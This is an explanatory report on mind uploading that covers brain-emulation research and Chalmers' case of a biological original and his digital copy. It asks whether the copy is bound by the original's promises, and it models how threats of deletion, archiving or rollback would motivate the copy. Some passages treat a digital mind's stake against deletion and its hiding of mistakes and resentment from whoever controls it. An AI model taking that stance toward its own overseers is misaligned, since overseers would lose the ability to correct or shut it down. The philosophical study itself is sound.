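# Uploaded copies that serve their originals: incentives and the inheritance of identity

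## What is an uploaded copy, and what would it be offered?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for reproducing a particular person's mind in a computer. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would record the structure and activity of a human brain in great detail, then write and run a program that works the same way. An upload, also called an emulation, is a program of this kind that thinks and acts as the person would. The economist Robin Hanson, who has studied how copying workers would affect wages, shortens "emulation" to "em". Nobody has yet uploaded a human or even a fly.

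People usually ask about uploading because they want to know whether they would survive it. Other questions come up if the person is still alive afterwards, because there is then both a biological human (the original) and a program with the same memories (the copy). The original might keep the copy running in return for useful work, and tell it that it will take his place when he dies. Would that give the copy a reason to work? Should the copy believe him? And can a copy take a person's place in any sense that the copy should care about?

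### Scan, model, run

Neuroscientists' progress with the fruit fly shows what each step of the procedure involves, starting with the scan. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how researchers stained a fly's brain with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The result was a connectome, a wiring diagram that records which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to the next).

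To simulate a brain from its wiring diagram, a modeller has to add what the diagram leaves out, including the strength of each synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it and the electrical properties of each cell. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this in 2024 with a very simple model of the fly brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *c* × *A<sub>ij</sub>*, where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses between them, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory, and *c* is a single constant for the whole brain. They used a known reflex to set *c*, choosing the value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove the motor neuron for the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum rate.

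The last step is to run the model and check whether it behaves like the animal. Shiu's group stimulated other sensory neurons in the program and compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments that switched particular neurons on or off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which Shiu co-authored, puts the agreement at 91% across 164 predictions. This is striking for such a simple model, but the predictions concern feeding and grooming, and a fly has no personal history for the model to reproduce.

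Copying a person would take more than matching their behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The copy discussed below is an emulation in this sense.

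### Three ways to upload, and one that leaves two people

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three main forms of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze the brain, take it apart layer by layer, and load what they find into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would attach to single neurons, learn to imitate them, and replace them until nothing biological remained. Nondestructive uploading would scan the brain in the same detail but leave it working.

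Only nondestructive uploading puts a copy beside a living original. After the destructive procedure there is an upload and no working brain. During the gradual one there is a single system throughout, partly neurons and partly circuits, and nobody ever stands next to his own replacement. (Chalmers also considers rebuilding a person from records such as brain scans, video and writings. Someone might do that while the person was alive, and he suggests treating it as one of the other forms with a delay.)

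The example depends on nondestructive uploading, the form furthest from existing practice. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that mapping a brain synapse by synapse requires dead, chemically fixed tissue, while methods that record activity across a whole living brain from outside, such as fMRI and EEG, cannot distinguish single neurons.

Research on whole brain emulation has produced models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, that join a nervous system to a simulated body and reproduce simple crawling. Researchers have also mapped the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and in September 2026 published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reported. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems joined a brain model based on Shiu's to a virtual body, and The Decoder's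 *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have emulated a fly's brain. But Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress", and Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. Researchers have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and are still tracing them. In the mouse they have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is 0.00007% of a brain of some 86 billion neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it. Researchers lack more than anatomical data. Nobody has recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons at once, most maps carry little of the chemistry that sets how strongly a synapse acts, and nobody knows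 which of these details a faithful emulation needs. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the shortage of experimental data is a worse obstacle than hardware, and emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For a human brain, Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates "likely a few decades".

### Dave, BioDave and DigiDave

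Chalmers describes a case in which uploading works. Dave undergoes nondestructive uploading, and the next day there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave will naturally think of himself as the original and of DigiDave as a side branch at best, and Chalmers finds it natural to say that Dave's possessions and friends belong with BioDave. He also uses the case to construct an argument that even destructive uploading is a kind of death. This report adds dates and an offer to his example. Dave is 40 when he has the scan, and BioDave dies at 75.

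BioDave and DigiDave therefore coexist for 35 years. Both start with Dave's memories up to the age of 40 and form different ones after that. BioDave ages, falls ill and perhaps marries again, while DigiDave works. Their characters and aims may also drift apart. "Divergence" will refer to this growing difference in memories, character and aims. By the end, BioDave has lived through 35 years that DigiDave knows about only secondhand.

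BioDave's offer to DigiDave has two parts. They are so different that it is a mistake to weigh them as one.

The first offer is that BioDave will keep DigiDave running for as long as DigiDave serves him. DigiDave receives this benefit as he goes along, and he needs no theory of personal identity to want it. Even if the wording is the same, how much the offer is worth to him depends greatly on what he expects to happen if he refuses. BioDave might pause the program and resume it later, in which case DigiDave loses time but nothing he has already lived through. BioDave might also roll him back to an earlier saved state, which would erase everything since then, or delete him, which would permanently erase his current state.

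The second part of the promise is that DigiDave will take Dave's place when BioDave dies. This happens only once, as much as 35 years after BioDave makes the promise, when he can no longer do anything about it. It could mean that DigiDave will then *be* Dave, so that Dave survives the death of BioDave's body, or that DigiDave will get what Dave had: the house, the name, and the standing with friends and courts. BioDave can help bring about the second by making a will and talking to his family. He can't grant the first, because as long as somebody keeps the program running, whether DigiDave becomes Dave depends on what persons are and not on anything BioDave signs.

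No single author proposed the whole bargain. The economics of emulated minds, the philosophy of duplication and the law each apply to a different part of it.

### Being the same and being exactly alike

Whether DigiDave could be Dave depends on what "same" means. Two new coins from one mint are the same in that nobody can tell them apart, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or exact likeness. The coin in a man's pocket tonight is the same as the one he put there this morning in that there is only one coin, which they call numerical identity. Neither guarantees the other. A coin that gets scratched in his pocket is still the same coin, and a perfect double of it in a shop till is a different one.

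Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. He would survive the twin's death, but if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would be dead, and the twin's survival would be at most some consolation. So DigiDave's likeness to Dave on the morning after the scan, however exact, does not make him Dave. Divergence also does not by itself show that he is somebody else, since BioDave at 75 is very unlike Dave at 40 and hardly anyone would conclude that he is a different man.

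One popular view is that psychological continuity, rather than likeness, makes a later person the same as an earlier one. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at different times. The view relies on chains because direct links can be lost. BioDave at 75 may remember nothing of being ten, but he remembers being 50, at 50 he remembered being 30, and at 30 he remembered being ten, so a chain of memories still connects him to his ten-year-old self. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) underlies much of what Chalmers writes on the subject, called this continuity together with the direct links "relation R".

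The links have to be causal. A stranger who happened to imagine Dave's childhood correctly would not be continuous with Dave. DigiDave passes this test, since he has Dave's memories because Dave had them and the scan carried them over. One chain runs from Dave at 40 to BioDave, and another to DigiDave. But unless someone updates the program, no chain runs from BioDave at 60 to DigiDave at any age, because nothing BioDave learned after the scan reached DigiDave. DigiDave is therefore continuous with Dave at 40, but not with the 75-year-old BioDave whose place he expects to take.

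### The assumption that the copy is conscious

So far we have called DigiDave "he" and written as if he has hopes and something to lose. That assumes he is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be him, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or be afraid.

Chalmers defends the assumption by imagining that surgeons replace Dave's neurons a few at a time with silicon circuits that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. Dave's behaviour never changes, and he says throughout that he is conscious. His experience could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it vanished at one particular replacement, the surgeons could divide that replacement into smaller and smaller steps. Unless the experience then faded gradually, a single neuron or less would have to make the difference between a full mental life and none, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely.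 If it did fade, Dave would at some stage have lost most of his experience while still believing that nothing had happened, and it is also hard to believe that a conscious being could be so wrong about his own experience. The remaining possibility is that consciousness stays throughout, and so ends up in a system that has the organization of Dave's neurons but none of the neurons themselves. If organization is enough there, it should be enough in a program that got the same organization from a scan.

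Biological theorists of consciousness deny this conclusion because they hold that consciousness is essentially biological and that no arrangement of silicon can have it. Chalmers remarks that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, and on their view consciousness is like wetness. He replies that nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness either, and that nobody has found a difference in principle between neurons and silicon. This shifts the burden of proof but does not quite settle the question. A biological theorist can accept that Dave's experience would fade. In the thought experiment, Dave would say the same things whether or not his experience was fading, so what he says is no evidence either way, and Chalmers concedes that such silent fading is logically possible. His argument makes it plausible, perhaps very plausible, that uploads would be conscious, but does not prove it. It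 also applies only to a perfect functional duplicate, so an upload with guessed synapses, like the model fly's, would need a further argument.

Even if the biological theorists are right and DigiDave only behaves as if he had interests, much of the problem remains. If the emulation is accurate, he will still plead, haggle, slack off and look for loopholes, because Dave would. We can still ask whether the offer will get him to work and whether he will treat the promise as credible, because these are questions about what the program will do. BioDave has to plan for a resentful DigiDave just as carefully even if nobody feels the resentment, and a court may still have to decide who gets the house.

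If DigiDave is not conscious, he has no stake of his own in the offer. Deleting him would deprive nobody of anything, and run time would be a reward only in the sense that offering it changes what the program does. The second part of the offer, BioDave's place, is weakened more. Chalmers points out that someone who thinks uploads lack consciousness may deny that the upload is the same person because they think it is not a person at all. In that case BioDave has nobody to promise his place to, and if he was counting on DigiDave to continue his own life past 75, he is mistaken and will never find out.

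## Would a copy of you want what you want?

If DigiDave is conscious and the scan was perfect, then on the first morning he has every desire Dave had, each as strong as it was. He and BioDave can still be rivals, for example when both want the same house. So BioDave can't assume that he hardly needs to make DigiDave an offer just because they agree about everything.

This also assumes a perfect copy. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), scientists don't yet know whether quantum mechanics limits how well anyone could scan, copy and predict a human brain. If it does, DigiDave's desires may differ slightly from Dave's from the start.

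### The same desire in two heads

John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes pushing his cart around a supermarket in search of a shopper whose torn sack was leaving a trail of sugar, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". An indexical is a word like "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry calls this "I" essential because the explanation of why he stopped fails if any other description of him replaces it. Believing "John Perry is making a mess", for example, would have stopped him only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

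DigiDave's first morning is similar. Dave knew for months that a copy would wake up on a server and go to work for BioDave, and he may have looked forward to it. DigiDave learns almost nothing that Dave didn't know, except that he is the copy. That alone may make him want to get out of a plan he liked yesterday.

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) makes the difference exact with a theory of desire. Lewis had previously thought, like many philosophers, that the object of a desire is always a proposition, which is a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been). On his new theory, a person wants to have a property, which is the set of all possible individuals that have it. If Dave wants to own a house, he wants to be one of the house-owners. If he wants somebody to finish a book, he wants to be one of the inhabitants of a world where somebody finishes it. BioDave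 and DigiDave inhabit the same world, so either both or neither will get their wish about the book, but one of them can own the house while the other doesn't. A shared desire can therefore set them against each other only if it is for a property that one inhabitant of a world can have while another lacks it.

In *Selfless Desires*, Daniel Nolan (2005) describes two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in identical hospital wards. Each knows that he is one of the two, and that D faces hours of painful surgery while E will probably recover smoothly. Each hopes that he is not D. In one sense they have the same hope, but only E gets what he hopes for.

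Some philosophers deny that beliefs about who and where one is form a special category, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* surveys their objections. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he intended. BioDave has a problem whichever side is right, because two people will say "I want to keep my house" about the same house.

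### A house, a daughter and a book

Suppose that Dave, at 40, owns a house, has a six-year-old daughter called Ruth, and has written half of a history of canals.

His desire to keep the house is selfish, and it produces conflict at once. DigiDave remembers choosing the place and paying for it. He can't sleep there, but he could rent it out and spend the money on running time, and then he might not need BioDave's offer. Their similarity makes the dispute harder to settle. People with different tastes can often compromise by each giving up what they value less, but BioDave and DigiDave start with the same priorities.

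BioDave and DigiDave can have some of the same selfish desires without conflict. Both want to be free of pain, for example, and relief for one usually takes nothing from the other. They come into conflict when only one of them can have something, or when one has to give something up for the other's benefit. Service is the second kind of conflict, because DigiDave does the work and BioDave gets the proceeds.

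Dave's love for Ruth is more complicated, but part of it is a wish that she be happy, whoever brings that about. Nolan argues that such wishes need not involve oneself at all. He would prefer a world where his parents lived happily and never had him to one where kidnappers tortured them to death before he was conceived. (He uses such cases against Lewis, whose theory treats every desire as a wish to be some individual or other, and so has difficulty with preferences among worlds in which one doesn't exist.) DigiDave can likewise want Ruth to be happy even in a future where nobody runs him. He would probably work late to pay her school fees without BioDave having to offer him anything.

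But Dave also wants to be at Ruth's birthday party and to have her come to him when she is hurt. Those wishes contain an "I", and BioDave is the one at the party. Ruth might manage with two fathers, but it is harder to imagine a wife agreeing to two husbands. People seem to notice this when they think about duplication. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants imagined one person splitting into two. They were less inclined to count both as the original once they understood the practical consequences, such as both sharing a bedroom with the original's spouse.

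The canal book causes the least trouble. If Dave simply wants the book to exist, both men want the same outcome, and DigiDave may work on it for nothing. If Dave wants to be its admired author, they are in conflict again, as they were over the house. Lewis compares a crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. BioDave can rely on DigiDave to serve the crusader's kind of desire, but not the snob's. But most of what people want from a servant is the snob's kind, such as more money, more leisure, and somebody else to do the paperwork. Carl Shulman's self-sacrificing groups of copies would need people whose crusading desires nearly always outweighed their snobbish ones.

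### Growing apart

The original and the copy begin to quarrel over the house while their minds are still alike. As their minds diverge, they gradually agree about less.

Different work would cause some of this divergence. If DigiDave spends ten years on BioDave's contracts and tax returns while BioDave visits archives, DigiDave may lose interest in canals or decide that the book's argument is wrong. Both might still say they want the book finished, but they would have different books in mind.

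Running speed could matter more, because a program need not run at the speed of a brain. At ten times that speed, DigiDave would gain 350 years of memories that BioDave did not share in the 35 years before BioDave died. BioDave could instead keep him at ordinary speed and run him only one day in seven. DigiDave would then be just five years older when BioDave died, but BioDave would get only a seventh of the work he would get by running him every day. Getting more work out of DigiDave therefore makes him less like the man he is supposed to replace.

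DigiDave also lives under someone who can switch him off, which Dave never did. He may learn to hide his mistakes, ask permission and keep his resentment to himself. BioDave will change too, as he gets used to giving orders to someone who remembers his childhood. Their different positions would make their characters diverge even if they did identical work at identical speeds.

We can only guess how far a copy and its original would diverge. james oofou (2025), in *What life will be like for humans if aligned ASI is created*, a forum post about uploading under artificial superintelligence (ASI), expects an upload to become "effectively a stranger" before even a small fraction of its immensely long life has passed. He proposes redesigning the upload with a bigger memory and a more rigid personality to prevent this. A commenter called Dagon replies that the diverged copies would be more like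 twins. Dagon's comparison seems better for 35 years at ordinary speed, but it is unclear whether it would still hold after 350 years.

Other forum writers have tried to predict how they would treat copies of themselves. One wants at least eleven, each in a different line of work, and is confident their main goals would stay compatible. Another says a copy would be a separate person, a great friend in some ventures and a bitter enemy in others. A third expects that he would value every copy equally at first but come to care less about them, because he would remember what he gave up for each favour and never experience the benefit. He thinks he would soon be no more generous to a copy than to a close friend, though he would still trust it to keep a bargain.

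These views come from introspection rather than evidence. None of these people has met a copy of himself, they chose to join the discussion, and they disagree with one another. They also imagine being their copy's equal or being in charge. The third writer's reason for cooling is still worth taking seriously because it depends on ordinary learning. It applies especially to DigiDave, who would bear a burden every working day and see BioDave enjoy the result.

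### Is DigiDave bound by what Dave promised?

Dave might try to deal with this in advance. The day before the scan, he signs a paper saying that he will serve the original if he wakes up as the copy, and DigiDave remembers signing it.

There are serious reasons to think DigiDave is bound by Dave's promise. He remembers making it as vividly as BioDave does, and he woke up intending to keep it, with all the reasons that persuaded Dave to sign. If BioDave at 60 has to keep a promise Dave made at 40, that is presumably because he developed from Dave in the right way, and DigiDave on his first morning is psychologically much closer to Dave than BioDave will be at 60. DigiDave also exists only because Dave expected the arrangement to work.

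On the other hand, if DigiDave is a different person, then he remembers a promise that somebody else made. A father can't bind his son to thirty years in a mill by signing for him, and giving the son a perfect memory of the signing wouldn't change that. The terms are also suspiciously one-sided. When people commit themselves to something unpleasant, they usually hope to gain from it themselves. Here Dave signed, BioDave gains and DigiDave does the work. DigiDave did get his existence in return, but he had no chance to refuse it on those terms.

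It is also unclear whom Dave made the promise to. Before the scan there was apparently only one Dave, so he made the promise to himself, and someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. If DigiDave is Dave, he seems to have as much right as BioDave to cancel the promise. If he isn't Dave, he never made it. BioDave could reply that both of them received the promise and that a release needs both signatures. That might rescue the paper, but only by giving DigiDave the same standing as BioDave.

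If DigiDave inherits Dave's obligations because he continues Dave's life, he seems to inherit a claim to Dave's property for the same reason. BioDave would like DigiDave to do Dave's work without getting a share of the house, and DigiDave is tempted to claim the share and refuse the work, but neither can consistently accept the inheritance of one and deny the other.

On balance, the promise does not bind DigiDave to decades of service on whatever terms Dave wrote down. It may give him some reason to honor terms that were fair to him, because he understands better than anyone what BioDave was relying on.

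A copy may not do what the original wanted him to do, as an example in the discussion under Wei Dai's LessWrong essay *Where do selfish values come from?* shows. A selfish person is about to be copied, and afterwards one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the person wants the chooser to give the other copy the two units, since he expects to continue as both copies and two is more than one. Afterwards, if the chooser is still selfish, he compares one unit for himself with none and takes the one. This happens without anyone lying or changing his principles, because "what is good for me" used to cover both copies and now covers only one.

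The essay connects this with a wider question about selfish values. DigiDave might decide that he was wrong to stop caring about BioDave's share, and try to restore the values he had before the scan. He might equally decide to freeze his values as they are now. Dai does not say which is right, but points out that someone who restored his values from far enough back would no longer be selfish at all.

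So a signed promise cannot make a selfish copy generous. It could still help if Dave keeps his word even when it is against his interests, because DigiDave will start out with the same disposition. BioDave can learn more about DigiDave's reliability from the promises Dave kept before the scan than from the wording of this one.

### Choosing terms as if you might be either

Dave could make the terms fairer by choosing them as if he might wake up as either man. james oofou treats copying as this kind of gamble, with a 50% chance of finding oneself in each continuation.

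On a scale of 0 to 100, BioDave's life might score 90 and DigiDave's 20 with full-time service, and 70 and 60 with light duties. If Dave is sure that he will wake up as BioDave, he chooses full-time service, since 90 is more than 70. If he thinks he has an even chance of being either, he chooses light duties, since their average score is (70 + 60) / 2 = 65, compared with (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 for full-time service.

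The averages don't always favour DigiDave. If full-time service raised BioDave's score to 100 and light duties gave the two men 60 and 55, an even-chance chooser would pick full-time service, because it averages 60 and light duties average 57.5. A cautious Dave could avoid this by giving extra weight to the worse life. Worse, averaging leads oofou to conclude that one should terminate one's biological self, because its life would be worse than the upload's and would lower the average. In Dave's case the worse life is probably DigiDave's, so the same reasoning would justify deleting him. One commenter objected, "speaking as the biological continuation", that he would not want to be terminated. DigiDave could make the same objection, so a rule for choosing terms has to count deletion as a loss to the man deleted.

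Oofou and Dagon also disagree about whether Dave faces a gamble at all. Oofou argues that the two streams of experience are separate and nobody will experience both, so which one you end up in is a matter of chance. Dagon answers that chance isn't involved because "it's all of them," since each will be conscious and will remember being the person who was scanned. Oofou is right that the streams are separate, but it doesn't follow that only one of them is Dave's. A coin toss has only one result, whereas both results happen after the scan, and Dave could know everything about both lives without finding a further fact that the 50% could be the probability of. Lewis's view offers a way to say which stream will be Dave's. He held, as Parfit explains, that two people share the stages before a division, although we count them as one until it happens. Even on this view, Dave's "I" would not refer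 to just one of them.

Dagon seems right that there is no gamble, but Dave can still choose as if there were one. Two people will have to live with his decision, and each will remember making it. Pretending he could end up as either is a good way to make himself think about both, even if it doesn't predict anything.

He probably needs the help. When Woike and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine splitting into two copies and dividing $100,000 between them, most split the money evenly. But neither copy was a surviving original. De Freitas and Rips, who describe that study, found that when there is any reason to favour one candidate, most people identify with just one. Which one they chose depended partly on whether the original survived and whether the experimenters asked them to imagine the scene from the copy's point of view. Dave expects BioDave to survive and will naturally picture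 himself going home, so he is likely to write terms that favour BioDave unless someone makes him imagine being the copy on the server.

He could also put off the decision until just after the scan. Suppose both men wake up in rooms that look and feel the same, though one room is simulated. "Which one am I?" now has a definite answer, but neither man knows it yet. They are in a similar position to Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world except which of the two gods they are. The technical report *Anthropic decision theory* considers a sleeper who may wake as either of two copies and can't tell which, and applies a principle of indifference under which she should treat both as equally likely. If BioDave and DigiDave reason this way, each will give himself an even chance of being the servant, and because their minds are still nearly identical, they will probably propose the same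 terms.

This would be better than Dave's paper in one important respect, because DigiDave would have agreed to the terms himself. But he would have agreed before he knew which of the two men he was, and once the doors open he would have the same selfish reason to back out as the copy in Dai's example.

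## When is continued existence worth working for?

After the scan, DigiDave may reject the plan that Dave made for him, so BioDave has to offer him something he wants for himself. BioDave first offers him continued existence. In a 1994 article for the futurist magazine Extropy, Robin Hanson asked what an upload would put up with in exchange for existing at all.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she doesn't mind whether one exists. She would keep whatever the two can't share, such as a painting, a spouse or her present job, so the copy would have to start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expects the copy to find life "worth living", meaning better than never having existed. That depends largely on whether the copy's wages, plus the interest on anything the lawyer gives it, would cover some minimum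 standard of living.

The copy, DigiDave, might be glad to exist even if he started in debt. Suppose his work earns 100 a day, his power and upkeep cost 40, and he needs another 20 for time off and pleasant virtual surroundings before he finds his life worth living. With the remaining 40 a day, he could repay a 100,000 loan for his hardware in 2,500 days, or just under seven years, ignoring interest. Hanson notes that the lender might be the original.

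The lawyer's copy is freer than DigiDave because it can work for anyone who will pay, and it keeps what it earns once it has repaid the loan. DigiDave can work only for BioDave, whose offer sets no point at which DigiDave has done enough. But the lawyer's copy is also at risk, since Hanson expects that copies who run out of money may have to be "evicted" from their brains and bodies.

Parents can rarely predict how a child's life will go. According to Oesterheld in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, people could better predict how a copy's life will go, because they would mostly create copies for particular jobs. He also thinks copies would seldom resent being created, since someone almost exactly like them chose it, though he admits some might.

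But Hanson's lawyer decides before the copy exists, while DigiDave has to decide afterwards, when he can't choose never to have existed. Dave might have refused to create anyone for a lifetime of tax returns, and DigiDave might still be terrified of deletion once he was living that life. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, call the awareness of death a central motivating force behind human activity, and DigiDave starts with as much of it as Dave had. So he might work hard to stay alive even though he would never have agreed to start that life.

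DigiDave's willingness to work therefore doesn't show that BioDave treats him well. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests a stricter standard, that people should treat digital minds so that those minds will probably approve of having come into existence. It adds that approval isn't enough, and that people should also try not to create minds whose lives will probably be wretched.

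### What the job costs and what refusing costs

Suppose BioDave asks DigiDave to organize twenty years of business records and will decide afterwards whether to keep him running. The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers.

Let *V* be the value DigiDave puts on continuing to exist after the job, and *c* how bad the job is for him, counting boredom, resentment and time he would rather spend on canals. Let *p* be the chance that BioDave keeps him if he does the work, and *r* the chance if he refuses. Let *s* be the share of *V* that deletion would destroy, given that BioDave and perhaps other copies will go on. *s* is 1 if DigiDave thinks their survival is no substitute for his own, and 0 if he thinks it is a perfect substitute.

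If he works, he can expect *V* − (1 − *p*)*sV* − *c*. If he refuses, he can expect *V* − (1 − *r*)*sV*. Working is at least as good as refusing when

(*p* − *r*) × *s* × *V* ≥ *c*.

If *V* = 100, *c* = 20, *p* = 0.9, *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, the left side is 0.7 × 1 × 100 = 70, well above 20, so DigiDave sorts the records. If BioDave is soft-hearted, or the law makes deletion difficult, *r* might instead be 0.8. The left side then falls to 10 and DigiDave refuses, though he values his life as much as before. He also refuses if *r* is 0.2 but he thinks deletion would destroy only a fifth of what he values, because *s* is then 0.2 and the left side is 14.

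The promise of continued existence therefore can't motivate a copy that has a secure right to exist. If BioDave has to keep DigiDave running whatever he does, *p* and *r* are equal and the left side is zero. The promise motivates DigiDave only to the extent that refusing is dangerous, which makes it hard to distinguish from a threat.

BioDave can make the promise more effective by raising *p* or lowering *r*, but he can't raise *p* above 1, which would mean he was perfectly reliable. When *r* is 0.8, that brings the left side to 20, just enough for this job. If the job required 30, he would have to make refusal riskier. This gives a kind master who wants more work from DigiDave a reason to become less kind, or at least to seem so.

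The promise also does not motivate a copy who sees deletion as mere forgetting, because his *s* is close to zero. He may still do the work if he is calm about deletion because he thinks he will live on as BioDave, since BioDave's gains should then matter to him too. Suppose the sorted records are worth 50 to BioDave, and DigiDave cares about BioDave's gains 80% as much as his own. The records are then worth 40 to DigiDave, which outweighs the job's burden of 20, so he has reason to do it without any promise. But a copy who is calm because he thinks nobody has a lasting self may have no special concern for BioDave either.

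### Is deletion death, or a lost evening?

Most people would probably put *s* near 1. Parfit imagines a man on Earth who will die within days, while an exact replica of him on Mars will live for another forty years. The two can talk, and when the man pinches himself the replica feels nothing. Parfit admits that it is natural to think the man's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, but he denies that it is that bad.

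To explain why, Parfit describes a sleeping pill he had taken. It let him stay awake for an hour, but in the morning he would remember nothing of the second half hour, so if he solved a practical problem during that time he had to write himself a letter. He once found such a letter underneath his razor and had no memory of writing it. Speaks (2018) compares the pill to the replica case in *Personal identity and division*, a set of lecture notes on Parfit's argument. We aren't terrified of taking the pill, and think it would be only a little better if the sleeper remembered his thoughts from the second half hour. So it should be only a little better if the replica had the last thoughts of the man on Earth.

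The pill is probably the closest thing to deletion that anyone has lived through, but DigiDave can fairly object that it isn't very close. No other Parfit was awake while he wrote the letter, whereas BioDave is alive the whole time DigiDave is. Speaks thinks this difference shouldn't matter much, because we also aren't frightened by Parfit's story of a man who divides his mind for ten minutes in a physics exam, tries two calculations at once, and then reunites it. But that man keeps both halves. To make the story resemble deletion, we would have to erase one half when it had finished its calculation, and that half might be frightened.

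The pill also erases only half an hour, while DigiDave could lose twenty years. Hanson suggested in *Extropy* that some uploads would see deletion as hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their experiences since the last copying. A forgotten party is also a much shorter loss than DigiDave's could be. Hanson thought many other uploads would dislike the prospect of such a "death" so much that they would turn down profitable chances to make copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the relaxed attitude to prevail, at least towards copies who end after a short task.

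*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, quotes him comparing copies to software. Erasing the last copy of a valuable program may be an enormous loss, but erasing one of many is a very small one, so he argues that deleting a copy made a few hours ago should usually be a small loss. The reviewer doubts this because each copy would be a fully aware person with its own identity. Hanson's comparison works for an owner, who can have another copy do the same job, but it doesn't show that the loss is small for the deleted copy. A better reason to think the copy loses little is that it was made so recently that deletion has less to destroy.

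If that is right, *s* grows as DigiDave gets older. On his first afternoon he has only a few hours of experience that BioDave doesn't share, and *s* might be 0.01. With the other numbers as in the first case, DigiDave finds the work worthwhile once *s* passes about 0.29. The promise is therefore weakest on the day of the scan, when the two men are most alike. As they grow apart, both the promise and BioDave's ability to threaten DigiDave become much stronger.

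DigiDave probably couldn't make himself less vulnerable by changing his philosophy. Parfit reports that he could believe his own theory at the reflective level, though with difficulty, and that he still had doubts and fears, which seemed to him irrational. A blog discussion, *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*, quotes a study of Tibetan Buddhist monastics, who denied especially strongly that the self continues through time. The researchers had predicted that this would make them less afraid of death and more generous. Instead, the monastics feared death significantly more than any other group, and were less willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. None were long-term meditators, and more practice might have made a difference. But if DigiDave says that he regards deletion as forgetting, BioDave can't infer that DigiDave will act as though *s* were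 low.

### What "I will keep you" could mean

In the model, BioDave either runs DigiDave or deletes him. He has other options, and some would let him keep his word while giving DigiDave very little. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written about the ethics of emulation, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death always stops experience and identity irreversibly and often involves suffering. BioDave could stop DigiDave painlessly and reversibly, or reverse only part of his life.

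DigiDave loses only calendar time when he is paused. A ten-year pause does him no harm if he mainly wants a long life, but it is a disaster if he wants to watch Ruth grow up, because she is six when he stops and sixteen when he starts again.

An archive is a saved state that BioDave has no definite plan to run. DigiDave values it roughly in proportion to his chance of waking up. Suppose BioDave threatens to archive him rather than delete him, and DigiDave thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will eventually run the archive. If he doesn't mind the wait, he stands to lose only 20% of *V*. So *s* is 0.2, the left side is 14 again, and he refuses to sort the records. The threat works only if he believes that nobody will restart him.

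An archive can also let someone delay a reward. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer needed. BioDave could archive DigiDave for a different reason, such as being unable to afford to run him for a few years, and owe him that time. But for a copy who cares about having experiences, being archived and never run again is no better than being deleted.

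Sandberg calls the loss of memories in a rollback a partial death, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), explores how close to death such a loss could be. He imagines a conscious AI person called Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and returns from a backup made five months earlier. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she has to retake her knitting course. She would have lost far more if the backup were ten years old, and Schwitzgebel thinks her loss would be much more like death if it dated from when she was five. Shriya isn't an upload, but the same reasoning applies to DigiDave.

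The more often BioDave saves a copy of DigiDave, the less DigiDave has to fear from an accident. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes, as the emulation experiences time. If BioDave always restored the latest copy, DigiDave would never lose more than five minutes, but BioDave could just as easily restore a much older one.

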